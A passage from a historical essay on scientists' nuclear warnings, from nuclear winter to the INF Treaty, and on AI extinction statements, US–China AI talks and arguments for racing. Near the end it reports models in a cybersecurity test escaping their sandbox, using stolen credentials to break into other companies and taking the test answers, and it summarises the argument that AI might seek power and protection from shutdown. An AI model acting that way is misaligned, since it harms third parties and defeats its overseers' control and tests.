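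Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, estimate that famine after the largest war would kill about 6 billion people. Both estimates assume that international food trade stops completely, and both assume more than twice as many warheads as the 2,000 in the National Academies' scenario for a war between major powers. Jehn cites research in which continued trade and rapid adaptation, such as moving crops and farming seaweed, prevent many or even all of the famine deaths, though such cooperation would be hard to sustain after a nuclear war. The estimates also leave out fallout, lost fertiliser, the breakdown of transport and ultraviolet light from damage to the ozone layer, all of which would raise the death toll. The ultraviolet effect looks comparatively small. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*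 (2026) estimates thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia after a war between India and Pakistan.

Even the worst of these cases leaves more than a billion people alive, many of them in the Southern Hemisphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, conclude that a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly but would leave survivors much less able to cope with other threats. The manifesto's warning about the end of the human race is therefore still unproved, but there is far more evidence than in 1955 for its claim that neutral countries would share the catastrophe. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report on these effects in 2027 (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). At Pugwash's own meeting on them in June 2026, speakers raised concerns about the collapse of supply chains (Pugwash, *Stockholm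 workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War*, 2026).

### A joint warning

Soviet and American scientists presented nuclear winter together from the start. Sagan and his colleagues announced their findings at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November 1983, before *Science* had published them, and spoke there with Soviet scientists by satellite. In December Soviet researchers joined Sagan at a forum in the US Senate. Sagan thanked several Soviet colleagues, including the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, for organising "independent confirmations".

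The confirmations were less independent than he implied, since Aleksandrov had worked at American research centres and adapted an American climate model. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) quotes a 1985 report to Congress in which the Pentagon complained that the Soviets "mirror back to us our own technical analysis" and used the subject for propaganda. But results from a borrowed model can still be correct, and Soviet scientists had given their own leaders the same conclusions.

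Nuclear winter also connected arguments about national interest with arguments about humanity as a whole, because even a government that cared only about its own country would have to consider the world's climate. If smoke from the enemy's burning cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests, even a first strike that met no retaliation would be a disaster for the attacker. Researchers later called this "self-assured destruction".

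Sagan concluded that both sides should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. The Pentagon agreed that the findings made preventing war more important, but said "we cannot lower our standards for deterrence because of any such hope". It reasoned that nobody could know what Soviet leaders believed about the climate, or whether they would remember it in a crisis.

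President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both took the science of nuclear winter seriously, at least in public. Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that a nuclear war might have no winner because "we would wipe out the earth as we know it", and he compared nuclear winter to the year without a summer that followed a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality". Robock and colleagues take these remarks as evidence that their field helped to end the arms race. The remarks show that the idea reached both men, but Gorbachev was speaking years after the event, and Reagan had been saying since 1982, before anyone had published the new calculations, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

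In November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared in a joint statement at Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." This was close to the simultaneous public admission that Bertrand Russell had wanted thirty years earlier. The statement did not require either government to give up any weapons.

### Velikhov and the answer to Star Wars

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, would have placed some of its weapons in orbit. It was far more ambitious than the systems limited by the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it revived the old argument over whether defences make war more likely.

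Velikhov led Soviet research on fusion energy and was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. In 1983 he and other scientists formed a committee against the nuclear threat. The committee, whose members included Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Space Research Institute, studied how the Soviet Union should respond to SDI. According to Spencer, Velikhov and Sagdeev became Gorbachev's most prominent scientific advisers and often met the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel.

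The committee argued against building a Soviet copy of the American missile shield. The best time to shoot down a missile is while its engines are burning, because one hit can then destroy as many as ten warheads before they separate and scatter among decoys. The engines burn for only a few minutes, so the satellites carrying the weapons must already be overhead, but they keep moving around the Earth. If only one in ten is within range of the Soviet launch sites at any moment, the United States has to put up ten for each one it needs. The Soviet Union could respond by adding missiles, building engines that burn out faster, or attacking the satellites first, all for far less than the shield would cost.

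Gorbachev adopted this "asymmetric response" in public, but he did not follow the advice completely. In 1985 his government approved a large research programme on missile defences and space weapons, and in May 1987 a Soviet rocket carrying a mock-up of an orbiting laser weapon failed to reach orbit. The scientists' argument still gave him grounds for refusing to pay for a full Soviet version of SDI, which the military industries were willing to build.

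American scientists also gave political advice. Soviet officials insisted that there could be no disarmament while SDI continued. In April 1985, Jeremy Stone, who had argued against missile defences since 1963, told his hosts in Moscow to pursue disarmament first, because Americans would lose interest in a shield once both sides were cutting their missiles. Evangelista quotes him as saying, "Disarmament in and of itself might be the answer to Star Wars." The Soviet government acted on that idea nearly two years later.

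### The test moratorium and the seismographs

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying among other things that nobody could verify a ban. Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States carried out about two dozen tests.

Velikhov tried to answer the objection about verification. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, letting each side monitor the other's main test site. Seismologists from American universities were soon installing instruments about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. They came without their government's sponsorship and operated the equipment themselves, whereas Khrushchev's "black boxes" of 1962 would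 have kept foreigners out. Von Hippel includes a photograph of Edward Markey, then a congressman, in the House of Representatives holding up the first seismogram.

The rock in that part of Kazakhstan is old, hard and quiet, and it carries high-frequency vibrations a long way. Small explosions are easiest to detect at high frequencies, where there is less background noise. In 1987 the stations recorded chemical explosions of only 10 to 20 tons. The experts at Geneva in 1958 had hoped to detect tests down to 5 kilotons, at least 250 times as large.

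A country could muffle a secret test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which might reduce the signal by a factor of about 70 and make a one-kiloton test look like an explosion of about 14 tons. The recordings suggested that nearby stations might detect even this, at least in favourable rock. But a few stations around one site could not cover the whole Soviet Union, so the recordings did not show that the country was free of tests. The Soviet side also required the Americans to switch off their instruments during Soviet tests when testing resumed.

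The stations' political effect was probably greater than their scientific one. By letting foreigners in, Gorbachev made it harder to claim that Soviet secrecy ruled out any agreement. In September 1986 his government accepted on-site inspection of military exercises in Europe, which earlier leaders would have treated as spying. In the United States, the House voted that summer to cut off money for all but the smallest tests. House leaders dropped the measure in October, as Reagan prepared to meet Gorbachev. The administration maintained that it had to keep testing as long as the country relied on nuclear weapons, an objection that better seismology could not remove. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

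### Sakharov and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986 and came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons. That January, Gorbachev had proposed abolition by 2000, and at Reykjavik Reagan told him that eliminating all the weapons would be fine with him. They failed to agree because Gorbachev would accept deep cuts only as part of a package that confined SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan would not give up testing it in space.

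Andrei Sakharov returned from exile in December 1986. At an international forum in Moscow in February 1987, he urged the Soviet government to cut long-range missiles without waiting for an agreement on SDI. He called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that German armies went around in 1940. If an opponent could defeat the shield cheaply, he reasoned, the Soviet Union could safely reduce its missiles while the Americans worked on it, and could stop the reductions if the United States ever deployed a dangerous system. He argued that tying missile cuts to SDI gave the program an importance it did not deserve and blocked reductions that would help both countries.

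Two weeks later Gorbachev separated the intermediate-range missiles in Europe from the rest of the package. Sakharov had spoken mainly about long-range missiles, and the government kept the link for those until 1989. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest political advisers, had also sent him a memorandum in late February recommending a separate agreement. Sakharov's speech may have made the change easier to defend, but the timing does not prove that it caused the decision.

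The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and Reagan signed in Washington in December 1987, eliminated all Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could at first carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the two governments had failed to agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven.

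The treaty's basic terms came from Reagan's 1981 proposal that neither side should have such missiles in Europe. Many people thought he had designed the offer for Moscow to refuse. Soviet leaders also had a strong national reason to accept the treaty, because American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. Gorbachev later compared them to a pistol held to his country's head. He spoke of humanity's survival when he defended the treaty, but a strategist concerned only with Soviet security could also have recommended it.

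### Explanations of the change

Evangelista argues that scientists and peace campaigners who worked across borders at least partly succeeded in restraining nuclear tests and missile defences, removing intermediate-range missiles and opening the Soviet Union to inspectors. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth also stresses the role of scientists, especially those behind the seismic project. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the antinuclear movement, gives more weight to mass protest in the West, which helped convince Gorbachev that he could disarm without inviting an attack. Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, the founder of Pugwash, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views. He was being polite, but the people he meant were his advisers, including Velikhov and Georgi Arbatov, who directed the Moscow institute that studied the United States.

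Non-offensive defence is a Pugwash idea that is unusually easy to trace into Soviet policy. It means arranging an army so that it can hold its own ground but not easily invade anyone else's. According to Spencer, Arbatov promoted the idea, which he had learned from a group led by the Danish scholar Anders Boserup. At the United Nations in December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from eastern Europe, together with units for crossing rivers under attack. Cutting any troops would have saved money, but removing the river-crossing units also gave up a means of invasion.

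Economic strain was still a powerful motive. The Soviet Union probably spent more than twice the share of its output on its armed forces that the United States did. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told his advisers that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its strength. He said this in private, with no need to impress foreigners, so it is better evidence of his reasons than most of his speeches. Economic strain explains why he wanted cuts, but it explains less well why he let American seismologists into Kazakhstan or proposed abolishing nuclear weapons.

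Neither American pressure nor scientists' advice was enough to change Soviet policy without a leader who wanted to change it. Those who credit American pressure point to Reagan's military build-up, the missiles in Europe and SDI, but all three began before Gorbachev took office. His predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, faced the same pressure and the same weak economy, and in November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Velikhov's committee was already at work by then too.

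The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 gave Soviet leaders direct experience of radioactive contamination that their emergency services could barely handle. Gorbachev later said that a single large missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls. The accident probably made him more determined and strengthened his case for openness. But his policy began before the accident, as he had stopped nuclear tests eight months earlier and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months earlier.

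Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons deserves more credit than his critics gave it at the time. Many of his officials were appalled by what he had been willing to discuss at Reykjavik, and a more conventional president might have avoided the subject. But his commitment to SDI made agreement harder. That commitment came partly from the same hatred of living under the threat of retaliation, which is one reason he found SDI so hard to trade away.

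The choice of Gorbachev as leader seems to have mattered most. He picked advisers who were already inclined to agree with him, so it is easy to exaggerate their influence. But he still needed practical steps for escaping the arms race. The scientists told him that he could answer SDI without matching it and could let in inspectors without endangering the country. Officials in the defence industries had little reason to tell him either of these things.

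### Access to one leader

The centralised Soviet state again gave trusted scientists direct access to the leadership. A general secretary and a small group in the Kremlin could decide to stop nuclear tests. American scientists, Evangelista notes, had to compete with other groups for a hearing. Even when they won a vote in the House, the president could resist it. But American opponents of nuclear weapons could organise protests and vote against the government, while a Soviet scientist such as Velikhov had nobody else to appeal to if he lost the leader's favour.

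The influence of Velikhov and his colleagues was fragile because it depended on Gorbachev. After 1991 they no longer had a patron at the head of the state, and the new Russian government was preoccupied with a collapsing economy and ethnic conflicts. Spencer found that later groups of Russian Pugwash members had less effect on policy. Gorbachev had changed the language of state policy without creating institutions that would require his successors to keep using it. Agreements lasted longer because breaking them had consequences, but the United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned, which Russia denied.

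### What remained of deterrence

Gorbachev never gave up deterrence in practice. The policy of "reasonable sufficiency", which Arbatov promoted, meant keeping enough weapons to retaliate without matching every American one. This allowed deep cuts, and the two countries signed a treaty reducing their long-range forces in July 1991, but the policy fell well short of eliminating nuclear weapons.

Russia later relied more heavily on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had promised in 1982 not to use them first, but Russia dropped the promise in 1993, when its conventional army was badly weakened. In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine, widening the conditions for nuclear use to include conventional attacks that critically threaten its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Russia now also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, a provision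 plainly aimed at Ukraine's allies.

The United States has kept its long-range missiles, submarines and bombers, along with the option of using nuclear weapons first. Nuclear winter has hardly entered its plans. Robock and colleagues report that the Pentagon's models of a nuclear war still cover mainly blast and some fallout, and that no key federal agency offers money to study the wider effects. Some strategists argue that paying too much attention to those effects would weaken deterrence, because an enemy might conclude that the United States would not use its weapons for fear of harming the climate.

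## AI researchers' statements on extinction risk, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, several hundred artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who has spent decades calculating how a nuclear war would cause famine, also signed it.

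Engineers train an AI model on huge amounts of data and reward the results they like, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They cannot yet reliably check what aims the training has produced. Money, computing power and protection from shutdown would help with almost any aim, so a capable system might seek them. If AI came to outperform people at science, persuasion and strategy, people might be unable to correct a system whose aims conflicted with theirs. Researchers also fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon or give a few people enormous power.

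### Four statements and their demands

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Two months after the request, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a statement on extinction risk that asked for no particular action. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signers, including the laboratory heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Several Chinese professors and a Russian researcher also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

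The Russell–Einstein Manifesto argued that the hydrogen bomb made it necessary to end war and limit national sovereignty, though its closing resolution proposed little. The one-sentence statement of 2023 identifies a danger but calls for no limits on sovereignty. It gives no probability and does not explain what making the risk a priority would involve. A president could agree with it and still conclude that his own country had to build the most powerful AI before someone less careful did.

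The organisers kept the text short because they wanted experts who were privately worried to learn how many others shared their concern. Russell had hoped for a similar simultaneous admission from governments, and the statement probably helped to produce one. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate, though they accepted no limits.

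Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb" in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Niels Bohr had such conversations with Roosevelt and Churchill, who responded by ordering enquiries to make sure he leaked nothing. Hendrycks added that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Most of that cooperation came after both superpowers had built thousands of nuclear weapons.

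The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, made a much larger demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The preamble's list of dangers includes economic obsolescence, lost freedom and control, and threats to national security, and ends with extinction.

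*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, among the first signers, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were not among the first signers.

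A prohibition would bind states far more tightly than the 1955 resolution. Every government with large data centres would have to enforce it and trust the others to do the same. The signers do not specify who would impose the ban or whose public would have to agree to lift it. If only Americans decided, nobody else would have a say in their own survival, but if every country had to agree, any one of them could keep the ban in place forever. Anyone drafting such a treaty would have to deal with Hobson and Corry's question about who speaks for humanity.

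Pugwash took up AI in July 2026 as an organising partner of the *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), held at the pope's summer estate near Rome. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports more than 200 participants, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that over a dozen laureates signed the resulting Rome Declaration. *Humanity at the Threshold* (The Elders, 2026) names two of them, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege.

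The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) treats the nuclear and AI races as one problem. Its signers want nuclear states to negotiate the elimination of their weapons within an agreed period. They oppose "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors without people, unless someone can monitor and halt it. They also want governments and companies to set up shared verification so that a coordinated slowdown is possible. The declaration ends with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest".

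The Rome signers' most specific request is for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the command and launch of nuclear weapons. The word "reckless" would make the treaty easier to sign but harder to enforce, since no government thinks its own conduct reckless. The signers' concern does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence, because a system that leaves a president less time to think makes accidental nuclear war more likely even if AI could never threaten the species by itself. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules.

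In November 2026 a different coalition criticised Anthropic in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems might escape human control and leave too much power in a few hands. It also says Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement shortly before Anthropic's first public sale of shares. The signers include Hendrycks, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the law professor Laurence Tribe, who had all signed the 2023 statement alongside Amodei. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, also signed.

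Unlike the other three, this statement is not an appeal to common humanity. Its signers ask people to reject one company's claim to act "in the name of the greater good", an objection close to Hobson and Corry's complaint about powerful groups that speak for everyone. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the front. This defence is strong only if the company's presence does not speed up the race much, and many of the signers think it does.

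| Text | In danger | Request | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | The human species | Governments should admit that a world war cannot serve their purposes | Eleven scientists and thinkers, one from a communist country |
| Center for AI Safety's sentence, 2023 | Humanity, through extinction | Make the risk a global priority | AI scientists and the heads of three leading companies |
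| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Livelihoods, freedom, national security and possibly the species | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | AI scientists, politicians, celebrities and tens of thousands of others |
| Rome Declaration, 2026 | Present and future generations | Slow AI, keep people in control of nuclear launches, eliminate nuclear weapons | Nobel laureates |
| MisAnthropic Statement, 2026 | Human control and the distribution of power | Reject one company's claim to be safe | Critics of AI, academics and some advocates of faster development |

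### The charges of distraction and self-interest

From the start, some researchers objected to talk of extinction. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for an influential critique of language models, responded to the March 2023 letter by arguing that imaginary superhuman machines distracted people from the real harms done by companies that exploited workers, took other people's data and concentrated power. That June, an editorial in *Nature* also urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday while AI was already doing damage.

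In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate problems, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments are good evidence about public opinion, but they cannot show whether legislators with limited time neglect one problem for the other. In 1963 governments did more in response to an immediate harm, cancers from fallout, than they had in response to the danger of extinction. AI campaigners might likewise do better to include present harms in their case.

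Other critics think the warnings serve the companies, because a product that might end the world sounds extraordinarily powerful to investors, and because a licence that only rich companies can obtain would keep competitors out. Altman had proposed licensing to the US Senate two weeks before the one-sentence statement of 2023 appeared. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked again what such companies had to gain by warning about their own systems.

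Self-interest does not explain all the signatures. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely, and many of the other signers were professors. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to play down the danger. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Companies that only wanted rules to keep out smaller competitors might have welcomed a law aimed at the largest models. But the companies' opposition also supports the critics, because leaders of two of them had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority the year before.

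### Meetings modelled on Pugwash

Some AI scientists have also tried the Pugwash Conferences' method of bringing together specialists from rival countries in private. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a similar exchange. Participants have included Bengio, Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The first meeting took place in England in October 2023.

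In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that developers should not let AI systems cross. Systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, and they should not seek power or deceive their makers. They also should not help anyone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. In Venice that September, the participants proposed ways to enforce these limits. Governments would register the most advanced models, and an international body would coordinate national safety authorities. A developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system was very unlikely to do serious harm. Funding for safety and verification research would eventually grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development.

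These proposals are far more specific than the Vienna Declaration of 1958, but their limits are hard to apply. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models were writing the large majority of the code it added to its own systems (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People still directed this work, so it did not clearly breach the limit on self-improvement. But as models do more of the work, human approval could become a formality.

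The evidence that Pugwash influenced several treaties, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty, is weaker than Gardels suggests. The best precedent for his purpose is the persuasion of Soviet scientists about missile defence, but there the American participants were making the same argument as their own government. The Chinese government already publicly endorses cooperation on AI safety, while the American government has grown hostile to international rules. Western participants may therefore find it harder to persuade officials at home than their Chinese colleagues.

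Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has counted about a dozen unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. In October 2023, weeks before his death, Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison urged the American and Chinese governments to begin talks on AI arms control. Kissinger had carried American terms to two Pugwash intermediaries in 1967. The number of unofficial dialogues reflects demand for such talks but is little guide to their influence. Any internal papers that record an official borrowing an idea from one of these dialogues will probably stay closed for decades.

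### American–Chinese talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to change its strategy to make this promise, since neither wanted a computer to start a war. The agreement included no way to verify that either side was keeping it.

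The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a 2026 newsletter from Concordia AI. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume talks. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". China's official announcement gave no details, but its ambassador in Washington had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. Kennedy had wanted a test ban partly to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and in both cases the United States wanted to restrain others without giving up its own lead.

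The newsletter also summarises the views of several Chinese specialists. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrower steps, such as sharing methods for testing models and setting up a channel for reporting incidents. She feared that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the promise about nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, but thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

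Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that the United States and China could each make both countries less secure by seeking safety through a technological lead. She also warned against making AI security an "all-purpose justification for securitizing" civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange. She wrote that China would not accept rules that the United States defined alone, and that the two powers should not govern AI without poorer countries.

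China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026, just before Xi visited Washington. After the visit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", with the next round in November, and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Less than a year earlier, campaigners had called for a ban on "superintelligence".

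The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent gave more detail on the American aims on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, while continuing to compete. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. More than 200 public figures had asked the United Nations in 2025 for binding safeguards by the end of 2026 (The Hans India, *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*), a deadline that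 Trump's position made look hopeless.

Xi's position resembles the Soviet one of 1946, because a country that is behind loses less from common limits than the leader does. China also wants the United States to relax its controls on advanced chips. Xi may mean what he says about human control, but American officials have reason to be sceptical. The incident channel is useful whatever the two governments' motives are. It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which helped leaders explain accidents and misunderstandings but did not limit any weapons.

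### National leadership and the case for racing

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before any of the extinction statements, mainly to slow China's military progress. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute examine major new models before release. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI plan that July was titled "Winning the Race". Officials renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks. Britain had already renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute.

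Washington thus absorbed the testing, keeping much of it but changing the reasons for it. It went further in the summer of 2026, when, according to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. An executive order that June also set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Safety researchers had long wanted outsiders to examine models before the public could use them. The administration adopted that idea but published few rules, and its restrictions protected American security rather than people everywhere.

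Nathan Sears had counted AI as a case where humanity securitization was failing. Scientists had warned since 2014 that advanced AI might threaten the species, but the great powers mainly treated it as a source of national strength. Trump's remarks at Shenzhen fit Sears's account of rivalry, though the restrictions of 2026 complicate it a little. For a few weeks, an administration committed to winning the AI race held back leading American companies for national security reasons. Such restraint can end as soon as officials decide that a rival is catching up.

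The most widely read argument for racing is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and would soon afterwards give its owner a decisive military advantage. He expected the American government to take charge of the effort and insisted that it stay ahead of China. The following month, Gideon Futerman applied Sears's theory to these essays in *Against Aschenbrenner*. He argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to make the race inevitable by presenting it that way, and was replacing concern for humanity with an argument about one nation's security.

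Aschenbrenner took the danger to humanity seriously, but he argued that a large lead would give a country time to work on safety. If making a powerful system safe took an extra year, a country with an 18-month lead could pause for that year and still be six months ahead, while a country with a three-month lead would fall nine months behind. Neither side would therefore pause in a close race. He thought a treaty between near equals would be unstable because either could break it and win quickly, whereas a leader could offer terms from a position of strength. Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, also argued in 2024 that democracies should first secure an advantage and then offer to share the benefits.

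This argument assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety and that its rival will not respond by speeding up. The United States had the longest lead of the nuclear age, four years from Hiroshima to the first Soviet test. In that time the two countries did not agree on controls, the United States enlarged its stockpile, and Stalin hurried his scientists. Defenders of racing can answer that a Soviet monopoly would have been worse. They are probably right, but that is a stronger reason to keep up with a rival than to try to win outright.

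*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote for strategists with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence. A state that saw a rival close to dominating AI would threaten to sabotage the project, by cyberattack at first and by bombing data centres if necessary, and the threat would discourage everyone from trying. The proposal gives national reasons for restraint, as Gell-Mann and Ruina did for missile defence. However, it looks less stable than mutual assured destruction, because a state would have to act first, on a guess about how far a secret programme had got, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is hard to miss.

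### How well the nuclear precedent fits

The 1955 manifesto's statements about extinction went beyond the evidence, but measurements of fallout already supported its warning of an enormous catastrophe. AI researchers have no comparable measurements. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 and found that the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. That figure summarises opinions, and nobody can derive it from measurements the way a physicist can estimate blast damage from a bomb's yield.

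An accident in July 2026 gave the warnings better support. Two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, were taking a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment. Nolan reports that they found an unknown flaw, reached the internet, used stolen credentials to enter the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and took the test answers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Modal Labs as a second victim and reports that OpenAI paused its own training. The models pursued a high score in ways their developers had not intended, much as the theory predicts. Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself, and the accident gives no reliable way to estimate the damage a far more capable system could do.

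In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to prepare for. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did, because businesses and public bodies take decades to reorganise around a new technology. That would leave time for ordinary regulation. They also fear that restricting powerful models to a few owners would make society more fragile. Their forecast concerns adoption, so rapid progress in laboratories does not refute it. But the July break-in happened during a test, so a model can harm other companies before anyone has adopted it.

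The signers of the AI statements also have more power over the technology than Russell's signatories had over hydrogen bombs. James Franck's committee is a closer precedent, because its members warned about a weapon they were helping to build, but the government decided whether to use it, whereas the head of an AI company can stop the company's work. The usual argument against stopping is that a less careful rival would take the lead. In late July 2026 more than 1,200 AI laboratory employees, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It did not ask any company to slow down yet.

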